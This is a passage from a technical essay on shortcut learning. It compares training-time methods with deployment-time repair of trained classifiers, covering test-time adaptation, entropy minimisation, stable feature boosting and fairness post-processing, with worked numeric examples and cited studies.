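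0.26 = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s), so s = 0.1.

The repairer has found, without any labels, that S now matches the label only 10% of the time. Predicting the opposite of S therefore gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the best shortcut-invariant predictor, which uses C alone.

The repairer doesn't need to recognise C or S in an input. A perfectly trained model gives its predicted label a probability of 97% when the features agree and 69% when they disagree. The share of highly confident predictions therefore falls from 74% to 26%. Since the predicted label always matches S, the repair is to flip every prediction.

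A modest batch of test inputs is enough to choose between reversing S and using C. Reversing S is better if S matches the label less than 20% of the time, which corresponds to S and C agreeing less than 32% of the time. The observed agreement would fall on the wrong side of this threshold about 9% of the time with 100 test inputs and about 0.3% of the time with 400.

The training data alone are not enough for this repair. They have the same distribution whether S later holds or reverses, and so does anything computed from them, even with independent noise added. The test batch has a different distribution in each case. A trained model plus a test batch is therefore not a garbling of the training data, and the simulation argument behind Blackwell's ordering fails. If S is equally likely to hold or reverse, the training data carry zero bits about which will happen, while a large test batch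 carries almost one bit for someone who knows that C is stable.

But the reversed rule still has a worst-group accuracy of zero. If S later returned to its original relation with the label, overall accuracy would fall to 10%. A test batch therefore helps with accuracy on the current inputs but doesn't guarantee accuracy after the next shift.

### How the same batch can mislead

The repair also depends on the assumption that C is still 80% accurate. Rearranging the formula for agreement gives

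(2c − 1)(2s − 1) = 2a − 1.

The batch determines only the product on the left, which is −0.48 here. The values c = 0.8 and s = 0.1 give this product, but so do c = 0.2 and s = 0.9. In the second case, C has reversed while S is as reliable as before. The model is still right 90% of the time, and flipping its predictions lowers its accuracy to 10%.

A larger batch would not help, because the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in both cases. Lin and colleagues' example has the same problem. If X₁ and X₂ agree on 30% of test inputs, X₂'s accuracy may have fallen to 10% while X₁'s stayed at 75%, or X₁'s may have fallen to about 21% while X₂'s stayed at 85%. The test batch shows how much the relation between the features has changed, but choosing which feature to trust requires knowledge from outside the batch.

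### Relearning the shortcut from a stable feature

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, generalise the successful version of this calculation. If C stands for the stable features and S for the shortcut, their theorem for a two-valued label has three conditions:

1. The probability of the label given C is the same at test time as in training.
2. C and S are independent given the label at test time.
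3. C still carries some information about the label at test time.

Under these conditions, the stable predictor and the unlabelled test inputs determine the best possible predictor for the test distribution. Their algorithm, Stable Feature Boosting, finds it as follows:

1. Use the stable predictor to give each test input a pseudo-label Ŷ, a stand-in for the missing label. Ŷ is 1 with probability P(Y = 1 | C).
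2. Estimate how often the pseudo-labels are right when the true label is 0 (ε₀) and when it is 1 (ε₁). The stable predictor's own probabilities are enough for this, provided they are accurate.
3. Fit a model that predicts the pseudo-label from S.
4. Correct this model for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

   P(Y = 1 | S) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | S) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

5. Add the log-odds of label 1 given C to the log-odds given S, and subtract the log-odds of label 1 overall.

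In the two-feature example, the pseudo-label is 1 with probability 0.8 when C points to label 1 and 0.2 when C points to label 0. It matches the true label 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When S points to label 1, C also points to label 1 in 26% of cases, so the pseudo-label is 1 with probability 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356. The correction gives (0.356 + 0.68 − 1)/0.36 = 0.10, which is the true probability of label 1 when S points to label 1.

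The correction affects accuracy. At 0.356, S looks like weak evidence for the opposite label, so C would outweigh it and accuracy would stay at 80%. At 0.10, S outweighs C and accuracy rises to 90%.

Conditional independence makes the correction possible. It means the mistakes in the pseudo-labels are unrelated to S once the label is fixed, so they weaken the apparent relation between S and the label by a known amount. The model can then learn how to use S even from the pseudo-labels of a stable predictor that is barely better than chance, given enough unlabelled inputs. Eastwood and colleagues give the statistical efficiency relative to true labels as ε₀ + ε₁ − 1, which is 0.36 in the example.

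They also show that without the conditions, the data can't settle how S relates to the label. Let C and S be independent fair coins. The label might be 1 exactly when both are 1, or exactly when C is 1 and S is 0. C has the same relation to the label in both cases, and the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution, but S is positively correlated with the label in the first case and negatively in the second. The same problem arises if C carries no information about the label, because the label might then equal S or be unrelated to it.

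A related method, proposed by Sun, Murphy and colleagues (2022) in *Beyond Invariance*, treats each combination of label and shortcut value as a single class. It estimates how the frequencies of these classes have changed in unlabelled test data and adjusts the model's probabilities to match. The method suits the shifts that Matton and colleagues allow but, as Eastwood and colleagues point out, it requires shortcut annotations, which are rarely available.

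#### Experiments with stable feature boosting

Eastwood and colleagues first used synthetic data much like the two-feature example. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. The shortcut matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. An ordinarily trained model scored 9.9% both before and after adapting to its own pseudo-labels. Stable Feature Boosting scored 74.7% before adaptation and 89.2% after, close to the maximum of 90%.

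On a second synthetic dataset, which violates conditional independence, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test data, or that a weaker condition is enough. On coloured digits, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data.

The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, adaptation improved accuracy by two to three points on each image type when the model had trained on the other three. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning. The large gains therefore come from tasks built around one strong, reversed shortcut.

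The adaptation step needs no labels, but the stable predictor comes from training on labelled data from several environments, with penalties that favour stability and conditional independence. These results therefore don't show that the same adaptation would work with any frozen model. Someone who has only an ordinary model needs another source of stable predictions, such as averaging over edited inputs.

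The probabilities from such a source would have to be accurate. In the two-feature example, equal-weight averaging gives 0.64 where the correct value is 0.80. Suppose S matched the label 25% of the time at test, so the best model would use C alone. With the inaccurate probabilities, the correction would make S appear to be always wrong. The repaired model would then predict the opposite of S and score 75%, instead of the 80% it could get from C.

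### When adaptation strengthens the shortcut

Most test-time adaptation methods, which update a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, don't separate stable features from shortcuts. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced a method that adjusts a model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs corrupted by noise, blur and other effects, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 50.2% for the best robust training method.

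Here a deployment-time method did better than a training-time one, but it had access to test inputs that the other method lacked. The test also involved corruption, which is a different problem from a shortcut. Entropy minimisation works best when confident predictions are usually right, and a reversed shortcut can make confident predictions wrong.

In the two-feature example, the model's log-odds are ±2.20 from S plus ±1.39 from C. The features conflict in 74% of the test inputs, where the log-odds are ±0.81, and most of the entropy comes from these uncertain predictions. A small step that reduces the average entropy increases the weight on S and decreases the weight on C. Accuracy stays at 10%, but the model becomes more confident, and the log-odds begin to lose the evidence from C that a repairer could have extracted. If the process continues long enough, the weight on C becomes negative,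 so the model treats C as evidence for the wrong label.

Entropy minimisation would strengthen S at the expense of C even if S's correlation with the label disappeared at test time instead of reversing completely, because the model starts out relying more on S.

#### When entropy minimisation removes a shortcut

The result can differ when the model starts in a better position. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear classifier whose score adds a contribution from the core feature to one from the shortcut. At test time, the shortcut is random noise unrelated to the label.

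If the core feature puts an input's score far from zero, noise from the shortcut can move the score towards zero or away from it. A move towards zero increases entropy by more than an equal move away reduces it, so the average entropy falls when the weight on the shortcut shrinks. If the core feature puts the score close to zero, noise in either direction makes the prediction more confident, so reducing entropy increases the weight on the shortcut. The overall effect depends on the balance between these two kinds of input.

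Chen and colleagues prove that the shortcut's weight shrinks towards zero under certain conditions. The core feature must separate the classes well, and its contribution must vary smoothly across inputs instead of falling into isolated clusters. The starting classifier must also be fairly accurate on the test distribution and not depend too much on the shortcut. Even with a good starting classifier, a few uncertain inputs can push the shortcut's weight up if the classifier is already so confident on most of the others that their entropy hardly changes.

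Their experiments show that a slightly stronger shortcut can make adaptation harmful instead of helpful. The images were a ten-class version of coloured digits, and colour was unrelated to the class at test. When colour matched the class in 95% of training images, entropy minimisation raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, entropy minimisation lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

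#### Experiments on spurious correlations

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports the harmful effect on two standard shortcut benchmarks. Within the worst group on Waterbirds, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Maps of the image regions that influenced the model showed that it focused more on the background in its confident mistakes and more on the bird in its confident correct predictions.

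The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. EATA and SAR are variants of entropy minimisation that use entropy to leave out unreliable inputs.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.05 | 64.90 |
| Tent | 9.80 | 54.14 |
| EATA | 17.98 | 52.38 |
| SAR | 12.36 | 53.41 |
| DeYO | 67.39 | 73.92 |

Every method except DeYO lowered worst-group accuracy. Much of this loss does not show up in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, Tent lowered the average only from 83.16% to 82.95%, but worst-group accuracy fell by more than ten points.

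Lee and colleagues explain why leaving out uncertain inputs fails. For a linear classifier, they call an input harmful if updating on it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. This happens when the features behind the prediction point, on balance, to the opposite class at test time, however confident the prediction is. Every test input in the two-feature example is harmful, so no selection of inputs would make the first update helpful.

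Their own method, DeYO, also tests whether each prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them to destroy the shape, and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It then updates the model only on confident inputs where the probability falls a lot, since shape must have mattered to those predictions.

DeYO's test works because it uses human knowledge that shape is the core feature. In the version of coloured digits where colour is stable and shape is the shortcut, the same test would favour the wrong inputs. DeYO therefore relies on an assumption that happens to be right for these benchmarks, and it doesn't escape the result of Lin and colleagues.

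#### More recent work

Later methods have improved on these figures. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports average accuracy 4.54% above DeYO on coloured digits and 1.37% above it on Waterbirds. But lower entropy remains an unreliable sign of success. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of DeYO on blurred photographs that differed only in random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, 34.6%.

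The result shows that very different models can satisfy the same objective almost equally well, although it concerns blur, which is not a shortcut. Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapted several copies of the model, encouraging differences between them, and combined their predictions. This improved accuracy by roughly one to four points in their main tests.

Other failures have little to do with shortcuts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, finds that a shift can merge clusters of inputs from different classes before adaptation begins. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested Tent as it adapted continuously to corrupted photographs with extremely unbalanced labels. Its average accuracy was 0.4%, compared with 30.6% for the same model without adaptation.

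Entropy minimisation can still work well under milder conditions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared three methods on small corrupted images. Tent, which minimises entropy, gave the largest average benefit, especially on the noisiest images, and none of the three methods collapsed over 256 batches of continuous adaptation. Good results on corrupted images are therefore poor evidence that a method is safe against a shortcut.

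### What a shift does and does not break

A shift alone doesn't change the result that training can do at least as well as repair, because the simulation argument also covers target rules under which the shortcut reverses. That guarantee fails when the repairer receives a test batch and the developer doesn't.

The obvious reply is to give the batch to both. Let B be the test batch, D the training data and W the trained weights. A developer who has D and B can train the model in the ordinary way and obtain W and B, so the lowest achievable expected losses satisfy

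R(D, B) ≤ R(W, B).

With the same information, the developer can again do at least as well as the repairer, whatever the shift. In the two-feature example, the developer can solve the same equation, reverse S and also reach 90%. The repairer's 90% is higher than the invariant predictor's 80% because the repairer had more information, so the difference is not evidence that trained weights are better than training data.

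The batch can also make the training data more valuable. In the earlier case, the weights preserve only the fact that C is right more often than not, and a repairer without a batch loses no accuracy as a result. With a batch, the repairer sees that C and S agree on 26% of examples, which fits c = 0.8 and s = 0.1 but also c = 0.9 and s = 0.2. Reversing S is better with the first pair of values, and following C is better with the second. A developer who learns from the training data that c is 0.8 knows to reverse S, while the repairer has to guess.

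To use the batch in practice, the developer would have to keep the labelled data and return to them after deployment. Researchers distinguish several adaptation settings by which data are available. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs together. Source-free domain adaptation uses the trained model and usually the whole set of test inputs, but no training data. Test-time adaptation also lacks the training data, and it receives the test inputs only as they arrive.

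Measuring what the training data still add requires giving two methods the same test batch and letting only one keep the training data. Tent's comparison with robust training doesn't do this, because only Tent adapted to the test inputs. In one adaptation experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the labelled training data and raised accuracy on CelebA from 81% to 88%, but they report no matching run without those data. These results therefore don't establish the size of the advantage in R(D, B) ≤ R(W, B), which could be zero.

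The synthetic experiment by Eastwood and colleagues gives every method the same test batch, but it varies the training method rather than access to the training data during adaptation. After adapting to pseudo-labels on that batch, an ordinarily trained model scored 9.9%, a model trained with an invariance penalty scored 74.9%, and Stable Feature Boosting scored 89.2%. The batch helped only the method that had learned to separate the stable feature from the shortcut and then used that feature to reinterpret the shortcut.

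## How well training-time methods use their extra information

A developer with the labelled training data can do at least as well as a repairer with only the trained weights, but only by using the data well. The inequality R(D) ≤ R(W) compares the best possible uses of the data and the weights, given unlimited computation, and real training falls short of that, sometimes badly.

### When free information helps

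A theorem from decision theory gives conditions under which extra information never lowers expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Suppose someone must choose an action without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Action j has utility uᵢⱼ if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. Before choosing, the person can make a free observation whose possible results are E₁, E₂ and so on. Choosing without looking has an expected utility of

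max over j of Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Looking first has an expected utility of

Σₖ max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The only difference between looking and not looking is that the person who looks can choose a separate action for each result. The expected value of looking is therefore never lower, and it is higher unless a single action is best for every result. Ahmed and Salow compare this in *Don't Look Now* to a government that can set the best tax regime for each state instead of one regime for the whole country.

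In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the assumptions. The person must have coherent probabilities, update them by conditioning on the result, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. The observation must not change the situation, as it would if someone lit a match to check that it was dry. Good also assumed that the cost of "collecting and using this evidence" is negligible, as quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. For a learner, the cost of using evidence includes computation.

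Even when all this holds, the gain is only in expectation. Ahmed and Salow point out that the expectation uses the person's own prior beliefs, and that a particular observation can still mislead.

#### Assuming that test data will resemble training data

Ordinary training treats the training data as a fair sample of the data the model will be used on later. In the two-feature example, this assumption makes the extra information harmful. An ordinary learner with unlimited training data is right 10% of the time at test, while random guessing is right half the time.

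This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The learner's prior gives S no chance of reversing, so the learner expects the data to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%. The prior is coherent but wrong, and the training data can't correct it because they look the same whether or not S will reverse.

A less certain prior leads to a different choice. Suppose the learner expects S to reverse with probability r and otherwise to hold. Following S then has an expected accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8r, while using C alone has an accuracy of 0.8. C is the best choice when r is between 12.5% and 87.5%, and above that range it is better to predict the opposite of S. A developer can therefore have good reason to ignore S while thinking it will probably hold, but only if the developer knows that S, not C, is the feature at risk.

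The objective can also be wrong. Even if S holds at test, following it gives zero worst-group accuracy, and maximising average accuracy does nothing to prevent this.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible theories of decision-making, Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a developer who can't assign any probability to a reversal. That failure depends on how an agent handles a sequence of decisions, so it doesn't affect the simulation argument, which compares complete procedures that the developer fixes in advance.

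Finally, the assumption makes computation on the core feature C look wasteful. In training, C adds only about a tenth of a bit of information beyond S and doesn't improve accuracy, so a learner optimized only for accuracy would not spend even a little computation to extract it. At test time, however, using C instead of S raises accuracy by 70 percentage points.

### When a shortcut takes over

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) derives exactly how strong a shortcut must be before ordinary training follows it, for a model much like the two-feature example. The classifier is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights by penalizing the sum of their squares. Li measures each feature by its correlation with the label, which is twice the share of inputs where the feature matches the label, minus one. In training,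 this correlation is 0.6 for C and 0.8 for S.

The classifier follows the shortcut on every input once the shortcut's training correlation exceeds that of the core feature. It then makes more errors than the core feature alone would only if the shortcut's test correlation is lower than the core feature's, and the additional error rate is half the difference. In the example, the test correlations are 0.6 for the core feature and −0.8 for the shortcut, so the additional error rate is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7, the same 70 points.

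Dependence on the shortcut is therefore not enough to predict failure. In one of Li's tests, the core feature has a correlation of 0.55, and the shortcut has one of 0.80 in training. If the shortcut's correlation falls to 0.70 at test, the formulas give an error rate of 15%, which is still better than the core feature's 22.5%. If it falls to −0.30, the error rate is 65%.

Li also considers a core feature that determines the label perfectly. The classifier still gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the core feature, so it makes no errors under any shift. This result holds for a model with two features of equal size, but not for larger models.

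### Shortcuts despite a perfect core feature

In many image tasks, the core feature determines the correct label, as hair colour determines whether a photograph should be labelled "blond". *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why ordinary training produces models that depend on shortcuts even in such tasks.

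In their simplest experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Each input had 300 numbers. One was the label itself, written as −1 or +1, which served as a perfect core feature. Another was a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples, and was ten times as large as the core feature. The other 298 were random noise.

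The classifier fitted every training example but was right on fewer than 40% of test examples, although a classifier that used only the core feature would have been right every time. It was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the data. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% where it did not.

#### Why gradient descent ends up there

Many different classifiers fit these training data perfectly. The loss alone does not distinguish them, because scaling up the weights of any one of them brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The result of training therefore depends on which classifier gradient descent approaches.

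An example's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. When a linear classifier can fit the data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the max-margin solution. That solution is the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 on it produces the same margin with a sum of only 0.01.

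The shortcut is wrong on some training examples. It gives each of these exceptions a margin of −1, which must rise by 2, and weights on the noise features can provide the increase. With hundreds of noise features, one example's noise hardly resembles another's, so weights that match the exceptions' noise raise their margins a lot and barely affect the other examples. If we ignore the small overlaps, memorising k exceptions with d noise features adds about 4k/d to the sum of squared weights. For ten exceptions and 298 noise features, this is 0.13, which brings the sum for the shortcut and the memorised exceptions to about 0.14, compared with 1 for the core feature.

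The experiment had about 100 exceptions. Memorising them all this way would cost more than 1, but a mixture of shortcut, core feature and noise still costs less than the core feature alone. In the mixture the classifier learned, the shortcut outweighed the core feature.

Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when the sample is large, exceptions make up less than a tenth of it, there are enough noise features relative to the exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. The theorem also covers classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem does not require an oversized model.

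#### A better use of the same data

The training data in this experiment contain enough information for a learner to reach perfect accuracy. When there are more examples than weights, only one kind of linear classifier gives every example exactly the same positive margin, and it uses only the core feature. Any weight on the shortcut would make the margins of ordinary examples differ from those of exceptions, and there isn't enough noise to equalize them.

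Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that reward a larger margin only up to a threshold and penalise it beyond that. These losses reduced dependence on the shortcut in several vision and language tasks, without using shortcut annotations in training. They matched or outperformed more compute-intensive methods that train two models in succession.

In the linear experiment, R(D) is zero errors, but ordinary training makes errors on more than 60% of test examples. This is direct evidence against the premise that the training-time learner uses its information optimally. The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Puli and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in neural networks.

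### Penalties that suppress the wrong features

Developers often penalise large weights, hoping to weaken a shortcut. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses such penalties in linear models. The models use some features that experts know cause the outcome, plus a mixture of other causes and shortcuts that nobody has told apart.

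An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of each weight and tends to leave only a few weights nonzero. If a core feature and a shortcut are perfectly correlated in training, the L1 solution may keep the shortcut and drop the core feature. A ridge penalty splits the weight equally between them. If the shortcut then reverses at test time, their contributions cancel, and the core feature has no net effect on the prediction.

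Hong and colleagues are right that a ridge penalty weakens core features, but their conclusion that it always reduces the weight on shortcuts is too strong. Their proof shows that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of features, and the weight on an individual feature can still grow.

For example, suppose the outcome equals a core feature with variance 1, and a shortcut with the same variance has a 0.9 correlation with it. Without a penalty, and with plenty of data, the weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.1 changes them to 0.725 and 0.225, so the penalty makes the model depend on the shortcut. In Li's model, too, a classifier with a ridge penalty gives the shortcut some weight even when the core feature is perfect.

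Some penalties are larger for features that are less likely to be causes. These penalties can work better, but only if the developer has good estimates of each feature's causal effect.

#### Which directions a penalty has to cover

*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) considers penalties on how far a model's internal representation moves when the input changes. The aim is to keep the representation still under changes that do not affect the label, such as sensor noise. Rajput proves that, in a linear model, the penalty has to cover every direction in which inputs will vary at deployment. If it misses one, some movement remains, however strong the penalty is. Rajput therefore recommends penalising all directions equally when nobody knows which ones matter.

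This default is less useful against a shortcut. In Rajput's linear formula, an equal penalty of strength λ divides the model's sensitivity to every direction by 1 + 2λ. The representation moves less, but the shortcut keeps the same influence relative to the core feature. A classifier that uses only the sign of the score would make the same decisions. Penalising only the shortcut's direction would reduce its relative influence, but the developer would have to know that direction. Rajput leaves spurious correlations outside the scope of the theory, so the result is at most an analogy for shortcuts.

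### Removing some shortcuts but not others

Real data often contain several shortcuts, and a developer may know about only some of them. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut can amplify its dependence on another. Alavi gives exact conditions for a related effect in a linear model trained on inputs edited so that the known shortcuts take random values.

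If a core feature matches the label 80% of the time, shortcut A 90% and shortcut B 75%, and all three are independent given the label, they contribute 1.39, 2.20 and 1.10 to the log-odds. Each contribution is positive when the feature points to the correct label and negative otherwise. Randomising a shortcut during training removes its contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

The table gives the log-odds of the correct label for inputs where the core feature is right. A negative value means the prediction is wrong.

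| Shortcuts pointing to the wrong label | Neither removed | B removed | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.68 | +3.58 | +2.48 |
| A | +0.29 | −0.81 | +2.48 |
| B | +2.48 | +3.58 | +0.29 |
| A and B | −1.91 | −0.81 | +0.29 |

When only A is wrong, the original model predicts correctly because the core feature and B together outweigh A. Removing B makes the prediction wrong. A's contribution stays at 2.20, but a benchmark that tests this group would make the model appear to depend more on A than before.

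Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as the developer removes more shortcuts, although it may not improve. Here, removing B leaves worst-group accuracy at zero. Removing A alone makes every prediction in the table correct, because the core feature outweighs B. In general, the developer can stop once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, and can reach that point fastest by removing the strongest shortcuts first.

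The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy in 99.4% of the 19,200 cases Alavi simulated. But this match depended on editing every training input. When Alavi edited only half of them, the removed shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Partial knowledge limits deployment-time repair in the same way. Averaging a frozen model's answers over both values of B removes B's support for the core feature and leaves A in place.

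#### Bad edits

Training on edited inputs can also teach the trained model to rely less on the core feature. Developers often use one model to produce the edits and another, called a validator, to reject any that change the core content. If the validator accepts such an edit, the example keeps its old label even though its core feature now indicates the other label.

Alavi derives how many such mistakes the model can tolerate. Let p be the share of inputs in which the core feature matches the label, and let u be the probability that the remaining shortcuts would give the correct label if they all pointed to it. The share of bad edits must stay below

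(p − u) / (2p − 1).

In the example with A removed, p is 0.8 and u is 0.75, so the limit is 0.05/0.6, or about 8%. Above this limit, the core feature matches the label in fewer than 75% of the edited examples, and B outweighs it. If the developer removes both shortcuts, u is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

A single bad edit can be enough to make a classifier rely on a shortcut if the training data are otherwise free of noise. Suppose the core feature is right in every example except the bad edit, and a remaining shortcut is right in all of them. The classifier can then fit the bad edit only by following the shortcut against the core feature. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. A ridge penalty made the classifier more tolerant of bad edits, so regularisation can help here, even though it can also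 make a classifier depend on a shortcut.

Isolated mistakes of this kind do less harm in deployment-time repair, because a bad edit to a test input can spoil the prediction for that input but doesn't change how the model treats others.

### Information that someone can afford to use

The bounds so far assume that computation is free. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. Let V be the set of predictors that someone can afford to use. The usable information that X carries about Y is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces the lowest expected log loss that these predictors can reach:

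I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f(Y | X) over all predictors f in V, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors in V that ignore X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing X can increase usable information.

Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two fair binary inputs differ. The inputs determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. But no logistic regression on these inputs can do better than giving each label a probability of 50%, so they carry no usable information for logistic regression. Replacing them with a single feature that records whether they differ raises the usable information to 1 bit. This adds no information about the label, but it does a calculation that the logistic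 regression could not.

The early layers of a neural network make information about the label easier to extract. An image contains at least as much of this information as the network's features do, but a linear classifier can usually extract far more of it from the features. Retraining the last layer benefits from this because it starts from features the network has already learned.

When the budget is too small to repeat the original training, a repairer who has the weights may therefore do better than a developer who has only the raw training data. This is consistent with R(D) ≤ R(W), because that inequality assumes the developer can repeat the training before applying the fix. Mutual information is a poor guide to the effort involved, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mutual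 information between weights and data does not determine how easily further training recovers a behaviour.

### When repair is as hard as learning again

Having the trained model can also be of almost no help in repairing it, as the proof of the lower bound in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows. Suppose a fair coin flip decides the label of each n-bit string. The repairer has k labelled examples and can ask the model for q more labels, where k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of strings. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose also that the model's answers are all correct.

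The repairer must produce a new classifier that works without the old model. One string's label gives no information about another's, so the repairer can do no better than store at most k + q labels in a table and guess the rest. A learner without the model can do as well by drawing about 2(k + q) random labelled examples, which on average include at least k + q different strings. Having the model therefore reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of about two.

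Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a separate classifier. The bound does not cover repairs that edit an input and query the frozen model again, as counterfactual test-time augmentation does. In the coin-toss example, someone who could keep querying the correct model would never make an error.

#### Tasks with structure

Repair can take much less work than learning when the labels follow a pattern. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The random number cancels out. Each of the three steps has at most a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. The user can make errors rare by repeating this with new random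 numbers and taking the majority answer, without knowing where the program fails.

The paper extends this idea to models of linear functions. To correct the value at one input, the repairer queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates. Repeating this and taking the median protects against points where the model is badly wrong. The number of labelled examples needed to learn a linear function of n variables from scratch grows in proportion to n. The repair needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n. But it magnifies small errors in the model's answers, by a factor that grows with n in the basic version.

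For some functions of binary inputs, the saving is in computing time. The paper gives a polynomial-time repair for a class of functions that researchers believe no method can learn that quickly from random examples alone. The repair also uses some labelled examples, so its advantage comes from combining them with the model.

All of these repairs require the model to be accurate on most of the inputs the repairer queries. A backdoored model can meet this condition, because the attacker may have changed its answers on only a few inputs. But a model with a reversed shortcut fails it on the test distribution. In the two-feature example, the model is wrong on 90% of test inputs, so a majority vote over many of them would reinforce the error. The repairer would have to query inputs in which the shortcut is absent or balanced, and would need to know what the shortcut is to choose them.

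## Post-processing and training constraints in fair classification

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have also studied whether to fix a model during training or afterwards, using both theorems and large experiments. Here the feature that should not influence the model is a protected attribute, such as race or sex. An in-training constraint changes the training objective so that the model treats groups more equally. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its scores, or the thresholds at which a score becomes a positive decision, separately for each group.

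### Equalised odds

Much of this work uses a criterion called equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier's prediction Ŷ satisfies it if, for each true label y and any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b).

For a lender, this means that among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan, and likewise among people who would default. The overall share of each group that gets a loan can still differ if the groups' repayment rates differ.

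If the attribute is a shortcut, equalised odds means that accuracy on each label doesn't depend on the shortcut's value. The shifts that Matton and colleagues allow change only how often each shortcut value occurs with each label, so a classifier with equalised odds is equally accurate under all of them. The converse also holds, because if accuracy on a label differs between shortcut values, overall accuracy will change when one of those values becomes more common with that label. So for accuracy on a two-valued label, equalised odds and shortcut invariance are equivalent. If the rates in the definition differ by at most r, such a shift can change accuracy by at most r.

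In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds in training still does so at deployment if the distribution of features for each combination of label and group stays the same. This holds even if the label becomes more common in one group than before.

In the two-feature example, a rule that follows S violates equalised odds as badly as possible, because it predicts label 1 exactly when S indicates label 1. A rule that uses only C satisfies equalised odds, because C and S are independent given the label.

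### Adjusting an optimal score

Suppose a trained model outputs R = P(Y = 1 | X, A), the true probability of label 1 given the whole input and the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best classifier under equalised odds then needs only R and A, and perhaps randomisation. Adding the constraint during training therefore can't do better than post-processing R, whatever the loss for each kind of error.

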